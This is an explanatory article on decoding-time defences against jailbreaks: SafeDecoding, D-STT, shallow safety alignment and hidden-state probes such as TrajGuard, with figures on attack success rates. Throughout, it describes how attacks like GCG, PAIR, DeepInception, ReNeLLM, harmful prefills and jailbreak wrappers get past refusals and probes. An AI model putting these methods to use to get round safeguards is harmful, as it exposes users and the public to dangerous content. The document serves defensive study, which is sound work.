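# When and where to intervene during text generation to block jailbreaks

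## What a trigger is and where it sits in text generation

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train chat assistants to decline dangerous requests, but some users look for wordings that get round this training. An operator can screen the request before the model starts writing, or inspect the answer once the model has finished. Other defences act while the model is writing. Each of these has a trigger, the condition that determines when and where it intervenes, and an action, such as stopping the answer, refusing, changing the odds of certain words, rolling back the last few sentences, or steering the model's internal state in a safer direction.

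### How a model writes an answer

The unit of writing is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, write the probability of the n-th token as

p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = softmax( f(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ),

where f is the raw score and softmax is the function that turns scores into positive numbers adding up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling rules draw at random from a shortlist, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until it hits a length limit or picks the special token that marks the end. Ordinary decoding never goes back to revise a token. The part of the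 answer written so far is the prefix, and the number of answer tokens in it is the generation depth.

The model turns the input into probabilities through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it holds one vector per token, the hidden state, which combines information about that token and the tokens before it. A probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, can produce a risk score with little extra computation because the model has to compute the hidden states anyway. *PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind that scores the text up to token t during the same pass through the layers that predicts token t + 1. The model processes the prompt before it starts writing, so a verdict on the prompt is ready before the answer begins. The alternative is a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a prompt or an answer is unsafe.

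Users see tokens as the model generates them only if the application streams the output. By default, OpenAI's API sends the whole output at once, according to its developer guide *Streaming API responses*. With streaming on, an application can display the beginning while the model generates the rest. OpenAI warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate, and its moderation scores arrive only after the full output exists. A developer who streams and relies on those scores alone will learn about an unsafe answer after the user has had the chance to read it.

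### Jailbreaks, and why refusals come first

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack through the prompt that aims to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusals. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with public weights on 264 prompts across eleven kinds of hazard, with and without eleven known types of jailbreak. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The share rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

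When a model refuses, it nearly always does so in its first words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The paper also tested the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, and forced each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text opening with an apology seldom continues with instructions.

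Safety training can get most of its effect by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response, and Qi and colleagues found that this is largely what it does. They compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. They call this shallow safety alignment.

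*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. First, people tend to put a refusal at the start of a reply, and the training examples follow that pattern. Second, training methods penalise large departures from the original model, which favours changing only a few positions. Third, early tokens largely determine what follows, so changing them is an efficient way to change the whole reply. Qi and colleagues add that people rarely write training examples in which the assistant gives half a harmful answer and then refuses, so the model gets almost no training in how to recover.

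Models have little practice at refusing once a harmful answer has begun, and they rarely manage it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) prefilled the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Refusal rates dropped from nearly 100% to below 10%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow safety alignment as a known property of current models, though its own design suggests that training determines where safety training has its effect. In that design, the model makes an explicit assessment and a decision before it responds, and the effect of safety training peaks around the decision token.

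### The same action at four different times

In a harmless example, a cinema's chatbot may discuss any film but must not give away an ending, and a user has found a wording that gets around the rule. The full answer would be 120 tokens long and streams to the user token by token. The first 60 tokens describe the cast and the setting, and the ending begins at token 61. To separate the trigger from the action, the example varies only the trigger. The action is always to wipe the answer off the screen and show a refusal.

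| Trigger fires | Evidence available | Cost | Ending already on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | The prompt | No tokens wasted, but the operator never learns whether the answer would have been harmless | Nothing |
| At token 10 | The prompt and a few words about the cast | Ten wasted tokens, and a judgement that still rests mostly on the prompt | Nothing |
| At token 80 | The prompt, the harmless part and the start of the ending | 80 wasted tokens and a visible retraction | 20 tokens |
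| After token 120 | Everything | The whole answer wasted | All 60 tokens |

The first two rows look best only because the table assumes that the trigger fires. If the only check runs before the first token and misses, the user gets all 60 tokens of the ending. A trigger sensitive enough to fire at token 10 will also fire on many people who wanted an ordinary review, because the first ten tokens don't distinguish the two cases.

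Several recent designs explicitly separate the two decisions. The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) only supplies a signal, and the application chooses whether to stop the stream, substitute a safe ending, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. *PGuard* also lets the application choose whether to report, interrupt or steer. *FreoStream* (2026) labels every token as safe or unsafe and assigns it an action, continue or block, although the action follows mechanically from the label.

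A trigger does not have to depend on evidence of danger. SafeDecoding reweights the probabilities of the first few tokens of every answer, whatever the user asked.

### The trigger as a stopping time

Write x for the prompt and yₜ for the t-th token of the answer, with t = 0 for the moment before the first token. A trigger is a time τ with one restriction: at every step t, the prompt and the prefix y₁ … yₜ must be enough to settle whether τ = t. Probability theory calls such a time a stopping time. Most triggers that rely on evidence have the form

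τ = min { t ≥ 0 : W(x, y₁ … yₜ) > b },

where W is a risk score and b a threshold. If the score never exceeds b, the trigger never fires. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the alarm time of a monitor in much the same way, with b set so as to limit false alarms.

A trigger can use only the prompt and the prefix generated so far, including hidden states, since the model computes them from that text. It can stop generation at the first token of the ending, provided that the monitor can recognise that token when it arrives. A trigger cannot be set to stop exactly one token before the ending begins, because whether the ending comes next depends on a token the model has yet to sample. A monitor can estimate the chance that the ending comes next and fire when that chance is high, but it will then sometimes fire on answers that would have stayed harmless.

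τ also depends on two further choices, the check schedule and the alarm rule. The check schedule sets where in the answer the defence measures risk. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, treat each checkpoint as a separate stopping time, with schedules ranging from a check after every token to a single check after the last. Their own system checks at the end of each sentence. The alarm rule turns the resulting series of scores into a decision, and can be as simple as acting the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold.

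### Three senses of "where"

The most obvious meaning of "where" is the position in the text, measured by how many tokens of the answer exist when the check happens. For an external guard model, this is the only "where" that concerns the protected model, because the guard reads only the text.

Using a probe also requires choosing which layer it reads, because safety-relevant information is not spread evenly across a model's layers. *PGuard* reports that its learned layer weights emphasized different layers in different models, so a layer that works well in one model may not work well in another.

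The token whose hidden state a probe reads is easy to confuse with the position in the text. The natural choice is the token the model has just written. Zhang and colleagues instead used the short header that chat systems insert before each answer to mark that the assistant is now speaking. They inserted this header again in the middle of the answer and read the hidden state there. Just after the prompt, states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. Deeper into the answer, the states separated at the inserted header but became more mixed at the latest written token, even though the depth and layer were the same. A report that a probe "works at token 100" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the token being read and the layer.

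### What to measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that yield an answer judged harmful. It depends on the judge and on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a common version counts a request as a success if any of K attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. ASR also doesn't measure when a defence intervenes, so two defences with the same ASR may intervene hundreds of tokens apart.

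A false alarm is a trigger that fires on a harmless answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) defines the false alarm rate as the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags at any step. Because a single misfire is enough to flag an answer, the error rate per token is a poor guide to the error rate per answer. Suppose a monitor checks each token of a harmless 300-token answer and has a 0.1% chance of misfiring at each check. If the checks were independent, it would misfire on about 26% of such answers. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring scores resemble each other.

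Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and it is a property of the whole system. A false alarm leads to over-refusal only if the system responds to the alarm by refusing, and a model can over-refuse even without a monitor.

The onset of harm is the first token at which the answer becomes unsafe. Lenin and colleagues place it at the start of the earliest passage that breaks the policy, so if an answer opens with a disclaimer and then gives a forbidden procedure, the onset is at the procedure. Detection delay is the number of tokens from the onset to the alarm. In the cinema example, an alarm at token 80 has a delay of 19 tokens. Schirmer and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity, the fraction of the whole sequence that has been generated when the alarm sounds, which here would be 80/120, or 0.67.

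Exposure is the amount of unsafe text that reaches the user before the action takes effect. It can be zero even when there is a delay. Yu and colleagues hold each sentence in a buffer and release it only after it passes the check, so the user waits slightly longer but doesn't see the unsafe sentences that the guard catches.

### Little evidence early, more harm later

These quantities all trade off against each other. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins with what one would first need in order to make a certain compound, and could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A guard that fires there will cut off legitimate teaching, but if it waits for certainty, it may let part of the procedure through. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which studies invented facts rather than harm, derives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens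 at a false alarm rate of 1%.

The clearest measurement of how evidence accumulates comes from mathematics problems. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues, 2026) had a small model solve school arithmetic problems and used its confidence so far to predict whether it would fail, so that a stronger model could step in. The predictor's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, was 0.60 after 16 tokens, 0.82 after 128 and 0.86 on the full solution, where 0.5 is chance. On harder problems, the AUC for the same small model was only 0.50, 0.58 and 0.78. But changing a few tokens altered the rest of the solution most often when the change came early.

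The analogy with safety holds for the evidence but only partly for the effects of waiting. A late hint may fail to rescue a solution, whereas a late stop still ends the answer, although it can't take back text already sent.

Safety monitors usually raise fewer false alarms if they wait to read the answer, but some can't make good use of the extra text. On two sets of harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, the six versions of PGuard wrongly flagged between 6.1% and 16.1% of prompts, and between 4.2% and 7.1% of answers. In the same comparison, NExT-Guard, an earlier monitor that also works from internal features, wrongly flagged 17.4% of prompts and 44.1% of answers.

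Unsafe answers are much easier to detect early when the harm starts at the beginning than when they turn bad halfway. In many collections, the harm nearly always starts at or near the beginning. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the first training set of Lenin and colleagues, only 2.2% contain any safe text before the harm. Of the unsafe answers it detected, *PGuard* reports flagging 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. That figure leaves out the answers it missed, and it counts from the start of the answer, not from the onset of harm. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream caught 76.5% of unsafe answers by the end of the first sentence on one standard benchmark. On their own benchmark, which includes the model's reasoning and follows risks as they emerge, it caught 25.7% by that point and needed six sentences to pass 90%.

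## Intervening on the first tokens of every answer: SafeDecoding

SafeDecoding has the simplest kind of trigger, a fixed position. It acts on the first few tokens of every answer and then stops. Xu and colleagues released it in February 2024 and presented it that August at ACL, a conference on language processing. Several later defences are modified versions of it.

In stopping-time notation, τ = 0 for every prompt, and the action covers tokens 1 to m. This trigger is never late, but it also fires on every harmless answer, so its false alarm rate is 100%. Any difference in how the defence treats harmful and harmless requests must therefore come from the action.

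### Training the expert

SafeDecoding needs a second model, the expert, which is a copy of the original with a much stronger tendency to refuse. Xu and colleagues started from 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud and weapons. They had the original model answer each query twice, used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that explicitly refused, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting query-answer pairs, at most 72 in total. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training took less than a minute per model.

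The expert has to be fine-tuned on refusals that the original model wrote itself. Fine-tuning on public datasets shifts the probabilities of a model's first tokens considerably, so the expert's likely first tokens may have little in common with the original's. SafeDecoding picks from tokens that both models rank highly, and if few overlap, it could be left with tokens that are ungrammatical or make no sense. Dolphin, one of the five models tested, is an "uncensored" model that hardly ever refuses, so Xu and colleagues had to write a system prompt telling it to reject everything in order to collect refusals from it.

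The expert performs poorly on its own because it tends to refuse harmless requests too. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to varied instructions from 1 to 10, the expert version of Vicuna-7B scored 3.46, compared with 6.70 for the original.

### Choosing one token

At each of the first m steps, both models compute probabilities for the next token. Write p for the original model's probabilities and p′ for the expert's. SafeDecoding first draws up a shortlist. It takes the k most probable tokens from each model and keeps those that appear on both lists, with k just large enough to leave at least c shared tokens. Each token x on the shortlist then gets the value

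P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x)),

and SafeDecoding normalises these values so that they add up to one. The main experiments used m = 2, c = 5 and α = 3. From the third token on, the original model writes alone.

Suppose the cinema chatbot now has an expert that has learned to refuse to give away endings. In this invented example, the original model's six most probable first tokens are, in order, "Sure", "The", "I", "As", "Here" and "Sorry", and the expert's are "I", "Sorry", "As", "Sure", "The" and "Unfortunately". The two top-five lists share only four tokens, so k increases to six, which adds "Sorry" and completes the five-token shortlist.

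| Token | Original p | Expert p′ | P with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.04 | −1.28 |
| The | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| I | 0.08 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| As | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Sorry | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

SafeDecoding picks "I" as the first token, where greedy decoding on the original model would have picked "Sure". It then runs the same calculation once more for the second token.

Two of the values are negative, so they can't be probabilities. With α = 3, the formula simplifies to P = 3p′ − 2p, which is negative whenever the expert's probability is less than two thirds of the original's. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalise the values. Dividing by the total, 1.02, would give "I" a probability of 167%. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) restates the method and mentions softmax as one way to normalise. Softmax would give "I" 57% but leave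 3% for "Sure" and 9% for "The". Setting negative values to zero and dividing by the new total would give "I" 69% and rule out "Sure" and "The".

None of this matters for greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used by default, because it picks the token with the largest value under either method. It does matter when the program samples. Xu and colleagues also tried top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Attacks succeeded more often as p rose, because the larger set included suppressed tokens again. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by keeping α between 0 and 1, so that P is a weighted average of two probabilities and can't be negative.

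When α is above 1, a refusal opening can also end up more probable than a compliant one even if both models rank the compliant opening first. At α = 1 the formula returns the expert's own probabilities, and at α = 3 it moves three times as far from the original model's probabilities in the same direction. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 0.50 and "I" 0.10, while the expert gives them 0.35 and 0.15. At α = 3 the formula yields 0.05 for "Sure" and 0.25 for "I". The refusal opening comes out ahead at this α whenever the compliant opening's lead in probability under the expert is less than two thirds of its lead under the original.

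Magnifying the difference between the two models helps with a disguised attack that moves the expert only slightly towards refusal. It is a risk for harmless requests, because it also magnifies any slight shift left behind by the refusal training. If the two models agree, p′ − p is close to zero and P stays close to p whatever the value of α. The gap between the models therefore partly serves as a detector, though SafeDecoding doesn't measure it or compare it with a threshold.

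### Results on the models of 2023

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models of about seven billion parameters, all from 2023, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. The results are clearest for Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, and the table gives its ASR under four attacks. GCG appends a program-optimised string of characters to the request, AutoDAN and PAIR search automatically for persuasive prompts, and DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction.

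| Attack | No defence | SafeDecoding | Expert alone | Expert as detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 8% | 30% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 8% | 70% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

SafeDecoding matched or beat the expert model that guides it on all four attacks, probably because an α of 3 pushes token probabilities past the expert's. It also kept nearly all of the original model's usefulness. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell only from 6.70 to 6.63, while the expert alone scored 3.46. The expert refuses too much, but this does little damage because it influences only the first two tokens, and the original model influences those too.

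In the test shown in the last column, Xu and colleagues asked the expert to classify each query as harmful or not, and applied the defence only when it classified the query as harmful. This detector missed most of the AutoDAN and DeepInception attacks, while the fixed window, with the same expert and no detector, stopped nearly all of them. The comparison is a little unfair, since the expert had been trained to refuse queries rather than classify them. Still, a fixed trigger doesn't rely on a detector, and in early 2024 the detectors that needed little compute were easy to fool. Self-Examination, which asks a model whether its own finished answer is harmful, still let through 88% of the DeepInception attacks on Vicuna. It also flagged so many harmless answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat that the model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 1.31, compared with 6.07 under SafeDecoding.

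Llama-2-7B-Chat already resisted most of the attacks, and SafeDecoding reduced the ASR of GCG on it from 32% to zero. SafeDecoding increased the average time per token by 3% on Llama-2 and 7% on Vicuna. Most of the extra computation happens on the first two tokens, so short answers are slowed proportionally more than long ones.

The defence did worse on models with little safety training. On Guanaco, the ASR of GCG fell from 98% to 18%. On Dolphin, the success rate of plain harmful requests from one benchmark fell only from 90% to 66%, and the ASR of DeepInception stayed at 100%. SafeDecoding can only promote tokens that the original model also ranks fairly high. In a model that hardly ever refuses, the tokens that open a refusal probably either rank too low to be promoted or are followed by a harmful answer as soon as the expert is no longer used.

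Xu and colleagues give two reasons for not reweighting at every step. It could make answers overly conservative and so less helpful to ordinary users, and running two models for the whole answer would be slow. They also varied m on Vicuna. ASR and harmfulness fell as m grew and levelled off from m = 2. (For the other two settings, they levelled off from α = 3 and c = 7, although the main tests used c = 5.) Reweighting more tokens would have slowed generation and added little protection against these attacks. But the experiment doesn't show how much it would help when an answer starts harmlessly and turns harmful later, because the attacks mostly aim to get the model to comply from its first words.

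### Why two tokens can be enough

SafeDecoding rests on an observation from the inventors of GCG: to get a harmful answer, it is usually enough to make the model begin by agreeing. Four months later, Qi and colleagues supplied an explanation with their work on shallow safety alignment. Their measure of how far safety training had moved a model at position k of an answer was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

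D(k) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / π_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ],

where π_aligned and π_base are the next-token probabilities with and without safety training, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D(k) is zero where the training changed nothing.

Shallow alignment comes partly from reinforcement learning, which scores the model on answers it has written itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening. Training therefore hardly ever penalises the text that would follow such an opening, and does little to change the model's behaviour at later positions.

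Controlling the first tokens of an answer can help both attackers and defenders. When Qi and colleagues made safety-trained models start with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few positions. An attacker can therefore undo most of the safety training by changing the model's behavior at those positions, and by the same logic, a defender can restore most of it by protecting them against a jailbreak.

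The number of opening tokens a defender must secure depends on how reliably those tokens lead to a refusal. In the experiments with base models, the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" prevented nearly all harmful answers, but "I apologize" alone left about 14% of answers harmful for both Llama and Gemma. A base model sometimes continues a bare apology as a polite preamble instead of a refusal. SafeDecoding relies on the chat model's own training to turn the opening into a refusal, which fits with its poor results on Dolphin.

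### Forcing a single token: D-STT

If the opening matters this much, a defence might drop the expert and write the first token itself. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with D-STT, the method in *One Trigger Token Is Enough*. They first found that when Llama-2-7B-Chat refused harmful queries, its first token was always "I". They then attacked the same model with GCG under four different defences, SafeDecoding and three that alter the prompt. With every defence, at least 98% of the refusals began with "I", and nearly all continued with "cannot fulfill" or "apologize". The defences thus led the model to the same few words despite their different designs.

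D-STT collects 72 refusals from the model, much as SafeDecoding does for its training set, and counts their first tokens. If a token y opens n of them, it gets the probability

P_safety(y) = n / 72.

D-STT draws the first token of every answer from this distribution and decodes the rest as usual. It uses no second model and no training. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this amounts to starting every answer with "I".

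An answer that starts with "I" can still either help or refuse. When Gu and colleagues asked Llama-2 under D-STT how to wrap a present, it began "I'm glad you asked!" and gave instructions. After a harmful request, safety training makes "cannot" a likely second token. The original model therefore still determines whether the answer helps or refuses, but one token later and based on the whole prompt. D-STT only removes openings such as "Sure", which would have committed the model to helping the attacker.

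Forcing more tokens removes that choice. On Llama-2, forcing one token lowered the average score on Just-Eval, a benchmark of 800 ordinary instructions, by 1.46%. Forcing the first two tokens of a refusal lowered it by 11.13% and left harmfulness unchanged. Forcing four lowered it by 23.50% and improved safety by about 3%. Most of the loss in usefulness comes from the tokens that distinguish a refusal from an ordinary answer.

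Gu and colleagues also tested whether any fixed opening would work by forcing the neutral word "Hi" instead and running the PAIR attack. On Vicuna, the ASR fell from 88% to 46% with "Hi" and to 6% with D-STT. On Llama-2, it stayed at 18% with "Hi" and fell to zero with D-STT. Disrupting the opening that the attack is designed to elicit thus accounts for about half of the effect on Vicuna and none of it on Llama-2. The rest depends on the particular token that the model associates with refusing.

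D-STT was less effective on newer models and against more elaborate attacks. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in a task such as completing a story, still succeeded in 46% of attempts on Vicuna, 38% on Qwen2.5-7B, 40% on Gemma-2-9B and 44% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.1, PAIR succeeded slightly more often with D-STT (16%) than without it (12%). A single "I" has only a weak effect on the rest of the answer, and a prompt that presents the harmful text as a character's words or a slide in a lesson can apparently override it.

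SafeDecoding did even worse in the same tests. ReNeLLM succeeded in 98% of attempts against it on Vicuna and 82% on Qwen2.5. On Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, SafeDecoding often chose the end-of-answer token immediately, so the user got an empty response, and Gu and colleagues left it out of the results for those models. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and retuning α or c might have helped. Even so, settings whose exact values seemed to matter little on Vicuna don't carry over to every later model.

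### Answers that refuse and then comply

Xu and colleagues report one failure that follows directly from the short window. In 31 of 250 responses, about one in eight, the model first rejected the harmful query and then complied, though they call such cases rare. In their example, Guanaco apologises for being unable to write the story that the attack asks for, then offers a general overview of the same material. The expert still influenced the choice of tokens during the apology, but SafeDecoding had stopped using it by the time Guanaco made the offer.

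The ASR metric used in SafeDecoding can hide this failure. It counts an attack as unsuccessful if the answer contains any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", whatever else the answer contains. The method raises the probability of these same phrases, so it can lower the measured ASR without making the answer any safer.

Because keyword matching is a crude test, Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The two measures differ most visibly for Guanaco under DeepInception, where the ASR with SafeDecoding was only 2% but the average harm rating was 2.54. Even if the 2% that counted as successes all got a 5, the answers that passed as safe must have averaged at least (2.54 − 0.02 × 5) / 0.98 ≈ 2.49, so many of them can't have been real refusals.

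The keyword count was roughly right for Vicuna, though it was badly wrong for at least one attack on Guanaco. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna's average rating fell from 4.70 to 1.12 under GCG and from 3.62 to 1.08 under DeepInception. With averages that close to 1, few responses could have contained harmful text after an apology.

Keyword scoring can also count a useless answer as a successful attack. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, a defence that splits the words of the prompt into smaller pieces had an ASR of 96% against one attack on Vicuna, but an average harm rating of only 1.66. They scored D-STT the same way, with a longer list of phrases. One added phrase, "It's important to note", could equally introduce a caveat in an answer that complies. The harm rating is the better guide for any defence that works by changing the opening words.

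### What a fixed window costs and what it misses

SafeDecoding intervenes on every answer, and most chatbot requests are harmless, so even a small loss of quality per answer adds up. Estimates of that loss vary a lot. On Just-Eval, Xu and colleagues measured a drop in average score of about 1% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama-2. Gu and colleagues measured drops of about 9% and 13% on the same benchmark and models. They also measured a larger slowdown, 15% on Vicuna and 6% on Llama-2.

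The loss is greater for harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the 250 such requests in XSTest, D-STT raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from 12% to 20.8%, although the increase was less than three percentage points for the other four models. A fixed trigger can't exempt these requests because it can't distinguish one request from another.

The best window length also differs between methods. D-STT uses one token and SafeDecoding uses two. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) applies a similar reweighting to models that take images as well as text, but it contrasts the real image with a noisy copy instead of using an expert model. In tests on LLaVA-1.6-7B, about five steps worked best, with a much smaller α of 0.3. Operators who use a fixed window have to find its length by experiment for each model.

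The fixed position is also easy for an attacker to learn. Xu and colleagues expected new attacks designed around SafeDecoding and suggested choosing m and α at random as a countermeasure. Gu and colleagues tested D-STT against a tailored attack that discourages the usual refusal words after the first token. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded in 32% of attempts without a defence and in none with D-STT. They argue that an attack that turns an answer harmful in the middle is much harder to build than one that targets the opening, because the attacker has to control a longer stretch of text. Qi and colleagues had found that GCG succeeds less often when it aims for a longer opening. On this view, defending the opening words is adequate as long as most attacks target them.

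That argument covers attackers who have to force a particular text out of the model, but not answers that reach harmful material naturally after a few harmless paragraphs. For these answers, whether a fixed window helps depends entirely on the prompt. In the cinema example, the ending begins at token 61. If the expert detects from the request that the user wants the ending, SafeDecoding can steer the answer into a refusal at token 1, however far away the ending is. If the request looks like one for an ordinary review, both models give similar probabilities, the reweighting changes nothing, and the window closes after token 2. The model then writes 58 more harmless tokens and reveals the ending with no defence in place.

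Wang and colleagues make the related point that models protected by this family of defences still can't recover once an answer has started badly. Any-Depth Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues, addresses this weakness by reassessing safety partway through an answer. To do this, a defence needs some evidence of risk that is available while the model is generating text.

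## Reading risk from hidden states: layer, token and depth

Reading a hidden state takes little compute, but a model produces many of them. A 32-layer model that has processed a 200-token prompt and generated 100 tokens has produced 9,600 hidden states, and the simplest probes read only one. Two well-documented monitors, TrajGuard and Any-Depth Alignment, read different hidden states.

### The last token of the prompt

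Probes usually read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the first position where it can reflect the whole request. If a probe catches a harmful request there, the user sees nothing unsafe.

The last token of a prompt is often a good place to read risk. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) scores a prompt by how far a hidden state points in a direction associated with harm. On Llama-8B, F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 86.3 with the last token, 84.1 with an average over all tokens and 80.6 with the first token. Two other models gave the same order. Adding 200 harmless tokens after the request weakened the signal somewhat, and F1 fell to 81.5.

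A jailbreak that wraps the request in a role play or false instructions can do more damage to a probe's accuracy. Doda (2026) measured this on three models in *Before the Last Token*, using the kind of probe found in SafeSwitch, a 2025 defence. SafeSwitch reads the last prompt token and activates a separate refusal component only if the probe fires. The probes had been trained on plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda tested them on new harmful requests, the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

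| Share of requests flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak wrapping | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest requests | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The wrapping must account for the drop, since the requests inside are the same. Unfamiliar requests alone don't explain it, because the probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks. A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flag between a quarter and a third of XSTest. In a design like SafeSwitch, if the probe doesn't fire at the end of the prompt, the refusal component never runs, even if the answer turns out to be harmful.

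Enlarging the probe did not consistently improve its detection of wrapped requests. The probe compresses the hidden state into 64 numbers before classifying it. When Doda widened this to 1,024, detection rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, hardly changed on Mistral, and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

A geometric measurement fits better. Doda took the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average missed jailbreak and calculated how much of its squared length lies in the part of the space that the probe uses. That share was 2.4% to 3.5%, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the direction from harmless to plain harmful prompts. A random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional hidden states would have about 1.6% of its squared length in any given 64 dimensions. So missed jailbreaks differ from harmless prompts at the last token, but almost entirely in ways that a probe trained on plain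 requests does not detect.

Doda also ran the same probes on every earlier token of the prompt. The original request could be located inside the wrapping in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the probe's score went above its threshold somewhere in the request and dropped below it by the prompt's last token. On Llama, the score averaged 0.998 at its peak in the request and 0.174 at the last token.

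This is weak evidence that the probe detected the harm and then stopped detecting it, because the highest score anywhere in the prompt also exceeded the threshold for every XSTest request. On Llama, that highest score averaged 0.998 for XSTest too. A probe trained only on last tokens gives unreliable scores at other tokens, so a high score in the middle of a prompt means little by itself.

The whole sequence of states turned out to be more informative than its peak. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved conditions. One learned from harmful prompts and one from harmless prompts. The score of a new prompt with compressed hidden states z₁ … z_T is

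s = (1/T) · [ log p_harm(z₁ … z_T) − log p_benign(z₁ … z_T) ],

which is positive when the harmful model explains the sequence better. This score caught 652 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, with false alarms on XSTest of only 6% to 15%, although the two models had never seen a jailbreak. Doda presents the method as a diagnosis and not as a finished defence. It still indicates that much of the failure comes from reading a single token, and that the prompt contained usable evidence all along.

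A harmful request doesn't always get a harmful answer, so even a perfect reading of the prompt wouldn't fully predict the model's behaviour. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) treats the harmfulness of the request and that of the answer as separate prediction targets. It compares readings from the middle of the prompt, the last prompt token, the first answer token, and an average over the first eight answer tokens. Probes trained on answers that a judge had labelled predicted the model's behaviour better than probes trained on short, separately generated continuations.

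### TrajGuard: watching the answer drift

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reads risk from the hidden states as the model generates its answer. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of harmless requests. As the answer grew, they moved steadily towards the region typical of malicious requests. This happened almost at once on Vicuna-7B, while on Llama-2-7B-Chat the states stayed in the safe region for more than 37 tokens. Even when a story or a cipher hides the prompt's purpose, the answer has to state the harmful content to be useful to the attacker.

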